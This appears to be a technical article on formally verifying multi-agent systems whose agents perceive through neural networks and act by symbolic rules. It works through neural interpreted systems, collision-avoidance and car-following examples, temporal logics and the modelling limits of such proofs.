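# Formal verification of multi-agent systems that combine neural networks and symbolic decision-making

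## Why checking each network on its own is not enough

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers require. If several agents perceive through trained neural networks and choose their actions by explicit rules, the proof has to cover the networks, the rules and the effect of every agent on the others. A group of self-driving cars is such a system if a network in each car finds the other vehicles in a camera image and a program then decides whether to brake. Since about 2017 researchers have become much better at proving properties of a single network, but proofs about each car's network are not enough to verify the group, because they don't cover the braking programs or the cars' effects on one another.

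### Agents, percepts and rules

An agent is a component, such as a robot, a vehicle or a trading program, that acts on its own to meet some objective. Its environment is whatever it acts upon but does not control. In *MCMAS*, Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) describe a multi-agent system as a distributed system whose agents act autonomously to meet private and joint objectives.

For a long time programmers wrote every part of such agents, but that approach breaks down for perception. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gives the example of handwritten digits. Formalising what separates a 2 from a 7 in all common handwriting styles is so hard that engineers train a network on labelled images instead. By contrast, rules for who gives way at a junction already exist in writing, and people can read and amend them. Many designs therefore combine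 a network with a symbolic component, which is a part that someone has written as explicit rules, logic, a planner or a program. The network turns raw input into a percept, a compact reading such as "vehicle ahead, 40 metres", and the symbolic component uses the percept to choose an action. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) calls an agent with both parts a neural-symbolic agent.

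Their running example has two aircraft, each with a collision-avoidance system made of neural networks. Every second the system issues an advisory, and the pilot accelerates up or down until the climb rate complies. The advisory is the percept, and the rules are the pilot's permitted responses, which leave the pilot some freedom. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a related benchmark from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. In this benchmark, a pilot who reads "clear of conflict" may choose a vertical acceleration of −g/8, 0 or g/8, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The model assigns no probabilities to these choices. Such a system is non-deterministic, and a proof about it must hold whichever choice the pilot makes.

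After the pilots act, the aircraft are in new positions, which the networks read a second later. This is a closed loop, in which actions change the environment that supplies the next input.

### Proof and testing

A tester runs the system, or a simulation of it, and looks for failures. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, a car follows a lead car that suddenly slows down, and over the next five seconds the gap must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The lead car may start at any position from 90 to 110 and the follower at any position from 10 to 11, with small ranges for both speeds. These ranges contain infinitely many starting points, so even a million simulations would leave almost all of them untested. Formal verification treats the whole range as one mathematical object and checks whether any point in it leads to a violation.

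*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that falsification, the deliberate search for a failing run, can prove a system unsafe but cannot prove it safe. Tool builders use both falsification and proof. The team behind CORA, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, first simulates random runs to look for a violation and tries to prove safety if it finds none.

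A verification method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false in the model. Soundness does not guarantee that the property holds in the real system. If the model assumes that pilots respond at once but real pilots need four seconds, the aircraft may collide even though the theorem is true of the model.

### States, paths and temporal logic

A state is a snapshot of every variable in the model. For the two aircraft, it would include the relative altitude, both climb rates, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the last advisory each pilot received. A transition is one step from a state to a possible next state, after all the agents and the environment have acted. A path is an infinite sequence of states q₀, q₁, q₂, … in which a transition links each state to the next. Non-determinism means that many paths can start from the same state. If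 two pilots each have three choices every second, a starting state has 9 successors, and after ten seconds there are 9¹⁰ different sequences of choices, about 3.5 billion.

Temporal logic is a notation for properties of paths. In its simplest form it adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds in this state and in every later one.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds in this state or in some later one.
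- φ U ψ ("until"): for some j ≥ 0, ψ holds in qⱼ, and φ holds in every qᵢ with i < j.

A requirement also specifies whether it must hold on every path or on at least one. For the aircraft, the natural safety requirement is "On every path, G (no near mid-air collision)". The benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as the aircraft being less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A requirement often covers only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, such as those in the next ten seconds.

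In model checking, an algorithm takes a model M of the system and a formula φ that expresses the requirement, and determines whether M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. If it does not, many tools also return a counterexample, a path on which the requirement fails.

### What a proof about one network covers

A feed-forward neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU layer with weight matrix Wᵢ and constants bᵢ computes vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), and a ReLU network is a stack of such layers.

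ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they are linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space. Consider a network with a single input x, two hidden nodes with the values max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output equal to the first minus the second. Only the first node is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. In both cases the output is a linear function of x (here, x itself). Once we fix which nodes are active, the whole network is linear and easy to reason about, but n ReLU nodes can have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive nodes, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

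Verifying a single network usually means showing that every input that meets one condition gives an output that meets another. The standard case is local robustness. For a classifier f, an input x and a tolerance ε, it requires that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. A problem in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify single networks, may consist of a classifier for handwritten digits, one image, one value of ε and a time limit, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

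Other properties relate more directly to the system's purpose. Katz and colleagues studied networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when it is close and on a collision course.

All of these are open-loop properties. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) defines open-loop verification as checking whether a network's output for a given set of inputs has certain properties. Closed-loop verification checks whether a dynamical system controlled by the network reaches its goal and stays out of unsafe regions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The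 open-loop example is a noisy image that the network still classifies correctly, and the closed-loop example is a car that keeps a safe distance over some time horizon.

### What it leaves open

Small errors can accumulate over that horizon. Suppose an agent tries to hold some quantity at zero. Each step of the loop multiplies the current deviation by a factor a, and a misreading adds at most ε. After k steps the deviation can be as large as ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹). With ε = 0.1 and a = 0.9, it stays below 1 however long the system runs. With a = 1.1, it can reach 116 after 50 steps. The network and any proof that its error never exceeds 0.1 are the same in both cases. Only a differs, and it depends on the rules and the environment.

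A robustness proof also holds only around inputs chosen in advance. In a closed loop, the system generates its own inputs, and one early misreading can lead it into states that nobody checked. Robustness also means only that small perturbations do not change the answer, so a network can be robust around an input where it misreads the altitude.

The decision rules determine whether a network's misreading has consequences, and sometimes it has none. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the safety decision of the vehicle's planner. A false alarm in a neighbouring lane, outside the car's path, may not change that decision. Distance also matters, and *The missing link* (2021) notes that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close and harmless when it is far away.

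Rules can also amplify an error. If a rule brakes whenever the gap is below 30 metres, readings of 30.1 and 29.9 metres lead to opposite actions. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports oscillating braking when perception outputs fluctuated near the controller's thresholds, even though the individual errors were small. The controllers failed because the perception outputs broke the assumptions behind their design, not because of a programming fault. Inspecting only the rules or only the network would therefore have missed the problem.

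This suggests that average accuracy is the wrong thing to optimise in a network if the aim is safety, and some direct evidence supports that. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a training method that weights each perception error by its later effect on safety. In a vision-based system for avoiding other aircraft, the method cut collision risk by up to 37 percent compared with a baseline perception system.

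With several agents, each network's inputs also depend on what the other agents' rules make them do. Suppose the network in one aircraft gets the geometry wrong, and the aircraft climbs when it should have descended. The network in the other aircraft gets the new situation right, its pilot changes the climb rate, and the first aircraft then has to respond to that change. The two aircraft may still collide even if each network is robust in the technical sense and each pilot follows the advisories exactly. The ARCH-COMP benchmark avoids this interaction by keeping the intruder on a constant horizontal course, whereas Akintunde and colleagues let both pilots react.

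Bak and Tran found in 2022 that ACAS Xu networks are unsafe in closed loop, in a paper cited by *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022). *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, states that open-loop tools cannot establish that a closed-loop control system stays safe over time. Single-network proofs are still useful as part of a larger safety argument, and *Vancomycert* combines a property of the network with a separate proof in a formal system.

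### Two research traditions

Model checking of symbolic multi-agent systems is older than the verification of neural networks. Lomuscio and Raimondi's *MCMAS* first described the tool of that name, which checks temporal properties as well as what agents know and what they can achieve by cooperating. In MCMAS, each agent has a finite set of local states, a finite set of actions and a protocol that lists the actions available in each state. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of variables (state-space explosion), but Lomuscio and colleagues reported in 2015 that techniques for managing this growth had made it possible to check systems with 10²⁵ states and more. Neural networks raise a different difficulty because their inputs are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. Kouvaros's 2023 overview, *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic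 Multi-agent Systems*, explains that in a symbolic system a tool can check in constant time whether a basic fact holds in a state. When the agents contain neural networks, the tool has to compute the networks' outputs over a possibly infinite set of inputs, which is an NP-complete problem by itself.

Early methods for verifying single networks handled only very small ones. Ehlers mentions one that used networks of 6 nodes and another for which 26 nodes were a challenge. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks from a family of 45, each with 300 ReLU nodes, and Ehlers handled networks with MaxPool nodes, which are common in image recognition. The same year, Huang and colleagues published a layer-by-layer search for misclassifications near a given input, which according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) scales to VGG16, a large image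 classifier. Kouvaros reports that his group's tool, Venus, went from networks of a few thousand nodes to networks of millions within four years. The verification competition VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools for 2026 and still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Until 2026, the competition's standard input language could not express properties that apply the same network more than once, which are needed to verify even two rounds of a loop.

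Akintunde and colleagues observed in 2020 that the tools for multi-agent systems did not support neural networks and that the network verifiers studied networks in isolation, so neither could handle a system that combined the two. Methods for closed loops existed, but they assumed that the controller was only a neural network. Akintunde and colleagues therefore proposed a joint model, the neural interpreted system. There has been progress since then, but Sasaki and colleagues write in 2026 that most work still concerns networks in isolation, and *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a community research agenda, finds that it is difficult to connect neural perception, symbolic reasoning and guarantees about the whole system's behaviour with existing techniques.

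Research on these combined systems has produced several kinds of evidence, which offer different guarantees. Some theorems establish which questions an algorithm can answer at all. Solvers can give exact answers over a few steps. For longer horizons, researchers compute enclosures, which are sets that contain every state the system can reach, or look for invariants, which are sets of states that the system never leaves. Others have proved properties for any number of agents at once, or solved games between agents that perceive their surroundings through neural networks. When a network is too large to analyse, researchers may still be able to prove something about a simplified copy, and when no proof in advance is feasible, a monitor can check each decision as the system makes it. An exact proof over five steps covers nothing after the fifth, and a proof about a simplified copy applies to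 the original only as far as the two agree.

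## How agents, networks, rules and environment are put into one model

Proving a property of a closed loop requires a single mathematical model that contains the networks, the rules and everything that happens between one action and the next percept. Akintunde and colleagues proposed such a model, the neural interpreted system. It extends interpreted systems, a standard way of modelling symbolic agents that MCMAS also uses, by having a neural network compute what each agent perceives.

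### The parts of the model

Each agent has five parts:

- Local states. A local state is a pair (prv, per). The private state prv holds whatever the agent's program keeps track of, and per is the latest percept.
- An observation function, obs. It takes the agent's local state and the environment's state and returns a new percept. A piecewise-linear network computes it, or several such networks combined in a piecewise-linear way.
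- A finite set of actions.
- A protocol, prot. For each local state it lists the actions that the agent may take, and the list is never empty.
- A local transition function, tr. It takes the local state and the actions of all the agents and the environment, and returns the agent's next private state.

The environment has its own states, actions, protocol and transition function, but no percepts. A global state consists of the local states of all K agents and the state of the environment. K is fixed in advance, so systems of unknown size need a different model. The system also includes a set I of initial global states and a labelling V, which maps each basic statement, such as "the aircraft are safe", to the global states in which it is true.

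The model represents limited knowledge by making the protocol depend only on the local state. If the network returns the same percept for a clear road and a blocked one, an agent with the same private state has the same options in both cases. However, because tr takes every agent's actions as input, an agent can record in its private state what the others did, even if it never perceived those actions. A modeller who doesn't want this has to write a transition function that ignores the other agents' actions, as Akintunde and colleagues do in their aircraft example.

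All the non-determinism comes from the protocols. Once every agent and the environment have chosen an action, the transition and observation functions determine the next state. To model a possible gust of wind, one therefore gives the environment two actions, "calm" and "gust", and a protocol that permits both. Since the action sets are finite, every state has finitely many successors.

### One turn of the loop

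The system moves from one global state to the next in four stages:

1. Every agent chooses an action that its protocol permits in its current local state, and so does the environment. They all act at the same moment.
2. Each agent updates its private state: prv′ = tr((prv, per), α₁, …, α_K, α_E), where the α's are the chosen actions.
3. The environment updates its state ℓ to ℓ′ on the basis of the same actions.
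4. Each agent observes the result: per′ = obs((prv′, per), ℓ′).

Agents act before they perceive, so each decision uses the percept from the end of the previous turn, and a description of the initial states has to include the agents' starting percepts. In stage 4, the inputs to the observation function include the old percept as well as the new environment. An agent's new percept can therefore depend on its previous one, and the aircraft example relies on this.

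### A car-following example

Suppose one car follows another, and the gap between them, d, starts between 4 and 6. The follower's perception network has a single node and computes p = ReLU(d − 3). If p is at most 2, the follower brakes, which widens the gap by 1. Otherwise it speeds up, which narrows the gap by 1. The leader may hold its speed, which leaves the gap unchanged, or slow down, which narrows it by 1. The gap must always be at least 3.

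This example has two agents when modelled as a neural interpreted system. The follower needs no private state, its percept is p, and its protocol permits exactly one action for each value of p. The leader needs no information, so its observation function can return a constant, and its protocol always permits both actions. The environment's state is the number d, and its transition function is d′ = d + f + l, where f is +1 or −1 and l is 0 or −1. The initial states are those with 4 ≤ d ≤ 6 and p = d − 3, and the label "safe" applies wherever d ≥ 3.

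If the gap starts at 5.5, the percept is 2.5, so the follower speeds up. If the leader slows down at the same time, the new gap is 3.5 and the new percept is 0.5. The follower now brakes. The gap then stays at 3.5 if the leader slows down again, or grows to 4.5 if the leader holds its speed.

The network returns 0 for every gap of 3 metres or less, so a follower 1 metre behind the leader has the same percept as one 3 metres behind. This does no harm here, since the follower should brake in both cases, but a rule for braking harder at 1 metre than at 3 could not work with this percept.

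The rule also creates a jump in the next gap when the current gap passes 5. At exactly 5 the follower brakes and the next gap is 5 or 6, but at 5.01 it speeds up and the next gap is 4.01 or 3.01. A tester who started only from the whole numbers 4, 5 and 6 would miss the dangerous starting points just above 5 and would never see a gap below 4, however long the simulation ran and whatever the leader did.

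### Two aircraft with advisory systems

The main example of Akintunde and colleagues, VCAS[2], is much larger. It has two aircraft, the "ownship" and the "intruder", and is named after VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance advisory system on board each. Six variables describe their encounter.

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| h | altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | −3,000 to 3,000 feet |
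| v_own | climb rate of the ownship | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per second |
| v_int | climb rate of the intruder | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation | 0 to 40 seconds |
| ad_own | last advisory to the ownship | one of nine |
| ad_int | last advisory to the intruder | one of nine |

The ranges for the climb rates serve only to bound the variables. They are very wide, since 2,500 feet per second is more than twice the speed of sound.

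Each pilot is an agent whose private state is the aircraft's climb rate and whose percept is the last advisory. The environment's state consists of h, the two climb rates and τ, so the climb rates appear twice, once for the pilot's protocol and once for the networks.

Each advisory system contains nine networks, one for each advisory it could have issued a second earlier, and runs the one that matches its previous advisory. That network takes h, the two climb rates and τ as inputs, passes them through seven hidden layers of 45 nodes each, and returns a score for each of the nine advisories. The advisory with the highest score becomes the new percept. For the intruder, the sign of h is reversed and the two climb rates are swapped, so that each system works from its own aircraft's point of view. Every second, the two aircraft run two networks with a total of 630 hidden nodes.

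A pilot whose climb rate already complies with the advisory applies no acceleration. Otherwise the protocol offers accelerations that suit the advisory, drawn from a list of eleven values between −11.7 and 11.7 feet per second squared. Akintunde and colleagues limit each pilot to two options, so a global state has at most four successors. If the pilots choose the accelerations a_own and a_int, then one second later the relative altitude is

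h′ = h − (v_own − v_int) − ½(a_own − a_int).

Each climb rate changes by the chosen acceleration, and τ falls by 1.

In the encounters they analyse, the ownship descends at 5 feet per second, the intruder climbs at the same rate, τ is 25 and both systems have just issued advisory 1. The intruder starts within 2 feet of a relative altitude h of −30, 10, 50 or 90 feet. If neither pilot accelerates, h increases by 10 feet per second. If the intruder starts at 90, the aircraft are moving apart, and h reaches 100 after one second and 110 after two. From −30 they first have to pass each other's altitude, which happens after three seconds, and h takes fourteen seconds to exceed 100.

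These choices limit what a proof about VCAS[2] can establish. In a near mid-air collision the aircraft are close both horizontally and vertically, but the formal model applies the label whenever |h| ≤ 100, whatever the horizontal distance. The analysis covers at most five steps, after which the aircraft still have 20 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. A state labelled "near mid-air collision" therefore means that the aircraft are close in altitude, not that they are about to collide. The starting set is also narrow, because only h varies, over a range of 4 feet. Finally, a real pilot can apply any acceleration in a range, but a proof for two particular values doesn't automatically cover the values between them, since a slightly different climb rate may lead the networks to a different advisory a second later.

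"Perception" here means only that the networks receive exact altitudes and climb rates as numbers, and they return advice. A camera-based system needs an additional component in the model to produce the image that belongs to each state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a perception surrogate for this, a learned model that generates the observations in place of the camera.

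### Where to put the network

Designers can also divide the work between networks and rules task by task, according to how much speed, transparency and accuracy each task needs, as Dennis, Farrell and Fisher (2023) propose in *Developing Multi-Agent Systems with Degrees of Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. Neural components are fast and can handle large amounts of data, but they are opaque. Symbolic components are much slower, but they can explain their decisions and are easier to verify. A self-driving car could therefore use learned components for sensing and low-level control, and a symbolic agent for the high-level decisions that a human driver used to make. Obstacle avoidance might need both, with a neural component to react in emergencies and a symbolic agent to reason when there is more time. Dennis and colleagues expect agents to fall short of their requirements at times, so they also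 want monitors that check each agent's speed and transparency while it runs. Their short position paper contains no formal model or experiment.

Often the network is the whole controller. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) studies such agents and points out that each must avoid others that move under the control of their own networks, whereas a lone robot only has to avoid a fixed region. A neural interpreted system can represent these agents if they have finitely many actions. The percept is then the action the network recommends, and the protocol permits only that action. VCAS[2] is close to this, except that its pilots have some freedom in how they comply.

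Agents may also learn what to tell each other. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) study teams of five to seven drones that coordinate through learned messages. They replace the learned policies with decision trees before verifying them. A neural interpreted system could instead treat messages as actions, because each agent's transition function already takes the other agents' actions as input. The set of messages would have to be finite, and the choice of message would have to pass through the sender's percept.

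A symbolic planner has to handle uncertain percepts over a whole sequence of actions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) connects neural perception to a symbolic planner in a closed loop and attaches a confidence score to what the system perceives. Its theoretical guarantees about planning depend on these scores being calibrated, so relying on the guarantees requires evidence that, for example, statements with a score of 0.8 are true about 80 percent of the time.

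### Memory, chance and what an agent knows

The networks in a neural interpreted system are feed-forward and keep nothing between steps, though they may receive the old percept as input. Any other memory is in the private state, which hand-written rules update. The follower in the car example could store there whether it braked in the last step. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) instead gives each agent a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network itself updates and uses in its next decision.

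Memory of either kind can preserve an error. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), the agent's next local state depends on its current local state and its percept, but not on the true state of the environment. A car that misjudges its position while looking for a parking spot may keep acting on that mistake after its network's readings are correct again.

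Models also differ in how they treat events that no agent controls. The leader in the car example is non-deterministic. From a gap of 5.5, the next gap may be 4.5 or 3.5, and a proof has to cover both. Suppose traffic data show the leader slowing down one time in ten. A probabilistic model would give the gap of 3.5 a probability of 0.1, and we could use it to calculate how often the cars come that close over an hour of driving. We can't calculate this from the non-deterministic model, but its proofs still hold if the leader turns out to slow down nine times in ten, whereas the probabilistic result would be wrong.

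*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) defines a probabilistic counterpart of the neural interpreted system. Events occur in the same order, but the sets of percepts and local states are finite, and an agent's next local state is partly random. In its parking example, a driver who perceives that a rival is closer to the spot they both want switches to another spot with probability 0.5. The environment is deterministic, although the results extend to environments with finitely many random outcomes.

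This probabilistic model assumes full observability, so an agent's strategy may depend on the complete state of the world, including things its network didn't detect. Perception errors still affect which actions are available and how local states change. In VCAS[2], by contrast, a pilot's strategy may depend only on the climb rate and the advisory. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) drops the full observability assumption for only one of two players.

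### Loose and tight coupling

Akintunde and colleagues describe their agents as loosely coupled. The network produces a percept, the rules use it to make decisions, and neither can access the other's internal workings. An engineer can retrain the network without changing the rules, but must then verify the whole system again. The research agenda *Making Embodied AI Reliable* favours this kind of symbolic interface because it lets verifiers reason about meaningful symbols rather than only network activations. The agenda describes end-to-end verification as computationally intractable and recommends proving a guarantee for each module on the assumption that the other modules meet theirs.

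Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, couple the two parts much more tightly. Their driving example has two networks that process the same dashcam image. One estimates the probabilities r that there is a red light and c that there is a car in front. The other gives probabilities a for accelerating and b for braking. The symbolic part consists of two rules. If there is a red light or a car in front, the vehicle must brake, and it must always do exactly one of braking and accelerating. The probability that both rules hold is

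b(1 − a) + (1 − b)·a·(1 − r)(1 − c).

The left-hand term covers the cases where the vehicle brakes, and the right-hand term covers those where it accelerates on a clear road. With r = 0.6, c = 0.8, a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the result is 0.4972. Since the formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, Manginas and colleagues can append it to the networks like extra layers. An existing network verifier can then process the networks and the formula together.

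They call an image robust if the probability stays above 0.5 for every small perturbation of its pixels. Finding the exact bounds is extremely hard in the worst case, so they compute an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true values but may be too wide. To measure the effect of this approximation, they ran a test in which a network recognises handwritten digits and the rules add them up. With five digits and perturbations of at most 0.001 per pixel, they certified 76.67 percent of the cases. A variant that treated the rules exactly and approximated only the network certified 78.31 percent. On real driving images, their method took about 0.09 seconds per image. It certified 96.82 percent of the images for perturbations of 0.00001, 82.64 percent for 0.0001 and none for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary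 digital image, so the certified tolerance is tiny, although some of the uncertified images may be robust because the intervals are too wide.

All of these results are about one input at a time. Manginas and colleagues don't model how braking or accelerating changes the next image, so their approach doesn't yet cover a closed loop. They contrast it with the work of Akintunde and colleagues, which handles behaviour over time but can't express probabilistic reasoning and relies on exact solvers that become too slow for large networks.

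### What the piecewise-linear assumption costs

In a neural interpreted system, the networks, transition functions and labelling must all be piecewise linear, and linear constraints must be enough to describe the initial states. Once the actions are given, one turn of the loop is then a piecewise-linear function, and so are several turns in a row. Solvers can handle such functions exactly.

The altitudes in VCAS[2] need no approximation, because the formula for h′ is already linear. Most physical systems are nonlinear. For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from a speed of v needs v²/10 metres to stop. One can replace this curve with straight segments that join points on it. For speeds up to 30 metres per second, three segments give an error of up to 2.5 metres, and thirty segments reduce it to 2.5 centimetres. A hundredfold gain in precision therefore requires ten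 times as many segments, and the solver has to consider which segment applies at every step of the horizon. Functions of several variables need even more pieces. The sideways motion of a car depends on both its speed and its heading, and thirty intervals for each make 900 cells.

Akintunde and colleagues argue that the assumption still allows a wide range of applications, because a piecewise-linear network can approximate a nonlinear transition function to any precision. Hosseini and colleagues make the same assumption and call it "insignificant". The assumption does little to limit which functions one can approximate, but a proof about the approximation applies to the real system only if the model includes a bound on the approximation error.

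In the car example, a small modelling error can make the real car violate a requirement that was correctly proved for the model. The model satisfies the requirement that the gap is always at least 3, and it assumes that braking widens the gap by 1. Suppose braking really widens it by only 0.9. If the gap starts at 5.05, and the follower speeds up while the leader slows down, the gap is 3.05 after the first step. In the model, the gap then stays at 3.05 for as long as the follower brakes and the leader keeps slowing down. In reality, it shrinks by 0.1 at every such step, so it falls to 2.95 in the second step and violates the requirement.

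If the modeller knows that the approximation's error is at most ε, the model can allow any next state within ε of the approximated value, so that the true next state is always among the possibilities. In the car example, braking could then widen the gap by any amount from 0.9 to 1.1, and the attempt to prove the requirement would fail, as it should. Such a range doesn't fit directly into the environment that Akintunde and colleagues define, which has only finitely many actions and a single outcome for each combination of them. The model of Hosseini and colleagues accommodates the range because its environment's transition relation returns a set of possible next states.

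Sometimes it is enough for the approximation to err on the safe side. Straight segments that join points on the braking curve never underestimate the stopping distance. Similarly, if an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet away from a point, the forbidden region is a disc, which linear constraints can't describe exactly. They can describe an octagon drawn around the disc, and a proof that the aircraft avoids the octagon also holds for the disc. However, the octagon's corners are about 541 feet from the centre, so some safe flights will count as violations. An octagon drawn inside the disc would be unsafe, because the middle of each side is only 462 feet from the centre, and an aircraft 470 feet away could count as clear.

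Making the inputs discrete also avoids the assumption. *BehaVerify* (2026) is a tool for behaviour trees, which are tree-shaped programs that choose a robot's action at each moment. Some of the leaves may consult a neural network. In the mode used in its experiments, BehaVerify runs the network on every possible combination of inputs and writes the outputs into a table, which becomes part of an ordinary finite model. The table is exact, whether or not the network is piecewise linear. But every input has to be a whole number from a limited range, and the table grows very quickly. For a single VCAS[2] network, with each of the four inputs rounded to whole numbers, the table would need about 6 × 10¹² rows. Rounding can also hide the problem one is looking for. In a version of the car example with only whole-number gaps, one could prove that the cars never come closer than 4, although a gap of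 5.01 can shrink to 3.01 in a single step.

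## What theorems say can and cannot be decided

Given a precise model of the closed loop, an algorithm can always decide whether a property with a fixed horizon holds, though it may take far too long to run. No algorithm can do this for every system if the horizon isn't fixed, even when the systems are very simple.

### Paths, branches and strategies

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as G (d ≥ 3) for the two cars, where d is the gap between them. Other properties require progress, such as F (d ≥ 5), which requires the gap to reach 5 at some point. This property fails from a gap of 4.5 because the leader may slow down at every step while the follower brakes, keeping the gap at 4.5 forever.

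If the leader holds its speed throughout, the gap alternates between 4.5 and 5.5. On that path, G F (d ≥ 5) is true because the gap keeps returning to 5.5, but F G (d ≥ 5) is false because it requires the gap to reach 5 and never fall below it again. Hosseini and colleagues call F G properties stability properties and G F properties liveness properties. They checked fixed-horizon versions of both on teams of two and four agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks.

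These formulas belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes one path at a time. A system satisfies an LTL formula if every path from every initial state does.

Computation tree logic (CTL) also describes how paths branch. It puts A ("on every path") or E ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator. AG EF (d ≥ 5) means that, whatever has happened so far, the gap can still reach 5. This is true of the two cars because the leader can start holding its speed at any time. It is true even though on some paths the gap never reaches 5. LTL can't express this property because it can't refer to paths the system could have taken but didn't.

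CTL doesn't record whose choices lead to which path. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in 2002, does this with statements about what a group of agents can bring about. Akintunde and colleagues use a version with a fixed horizon. Its formulas combine basic statements with "and", "or" and two operators, where Γ is any group of agents and may include the environment:

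- ⟪Γ⟫Xᵏ φ: the group Γ can bring about φ at step k.
- ⟦Γ⟧Xᵏ φ: φ holds at step k whatever Γ does.

⟪leader⟫X (d ≥ 4) is true from every initial gap between 4 and 6, because if the leader holds its speed, a gap of up to 5 grows by 1, and a larger gap shrinks by 1 but stays above 4. However, ⟦leader⟧X (d ≥ 4) is false at 5.5, because the gap falls to 3.5 if the leader slows down.

The formal definition of ⟦Γ⟧ is weaker than the wording "whatever Γ does" suggests. It requires only that, for each choice Γ could make, φ holds in some possible next state. At a gap of 5.5, the follower has to speed up, and the next gap is 4.5 or 3.5, depending on the leader. ⟦follower⟧X (d ≥ 4) is true because the next gap could be 4.5. A more accurate reading is "Γ cannot prevent φ", which is how Akintunde and colleagues explain the formula they test about the intruder aircraft.

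The difference matters for safety claims. Suppose Ann and Bob drive towards each other on a narrow lane and pass safely only if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. Neither driver can secure a safe pass alone, so ⟪Ann⟫X safe is false. But ⟦Bob⟧X safe is true, because whichever way Bob swerves, Ann has a move that matches. Proving ⟦Bob⟧X safe would therefore not show that the cars will pass safely.

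If Γ contains all the agents and the environment, ⟪Γ⟫X means the same as EX and ⟦Γ⟧X the same as AX, so the logic includes CTL with a fixed horizon. Both operators apply only to step k. For example, the gap can fall from 5.5 to 3.5 at step 1 and recover to 4.5 at step 2, and a formula about step 2 does not cover the drop to 3.5. A formula that constrains every step has to nest the operators, as in d ≥ 4 ∧ ⟪leader⟫X (d ≥ 4 ∧ ⟪leader⟫X (d ≥ 4)).

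### Whether an agent could carry out the strategy

Akintunde and colleagues define a strategy as a function from an agent's local state to a set of permitted actions. They describe their semantics, which MCMAS also uses, as memoryless, with incomplete information, and non-uniform. Memoryless means that a strategy does not depend on earlier states. Incomplete information means that the local state may leave out part of the global state. Non-uniform means that an agent may act differently in two global states that it cannot tell apart.

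A strategy is a function of the local state, but it returns a set of actions, and the definition lets the action picked from that set differ between global states with the same local state. Akintunde and colleagues also prove that ⟪Γ⟫Xᵏ is equivalent to k nested copies of ⟪Γ⟫X, and in the proof the group adopts a new strategy in every state it reaches. So a formula can be true because a suitable action exists in every global state, even if the agent cannot tell which state it is in.

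The leader in the car example is such an agent. It perceives nothing about the gap and stores nothing, so its local state is always the same. Suppose the gap must be between 4 and 5 after one step. If the gap is at most 5, the leader can slow down, which leaves the gap unchanged. If it is more than 5, the leader can hold its speed, which brings the gap down to between 4 and 5. The leader has a suitable action for every initial gap, so ⟪leader⟫X (4 ≤ d ≤ 5) is true of the system.

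However, the leader could not do this using only what it perceives. If it always slows down, a gap of 5.5 becomes 3.5, and if it always holds its speed, a gap of 4.5 becomes 5.5. But it can guarantee a gap of at least 4 without perceiving anything, by always holding its speed. A verifier would report "true" in both cases.

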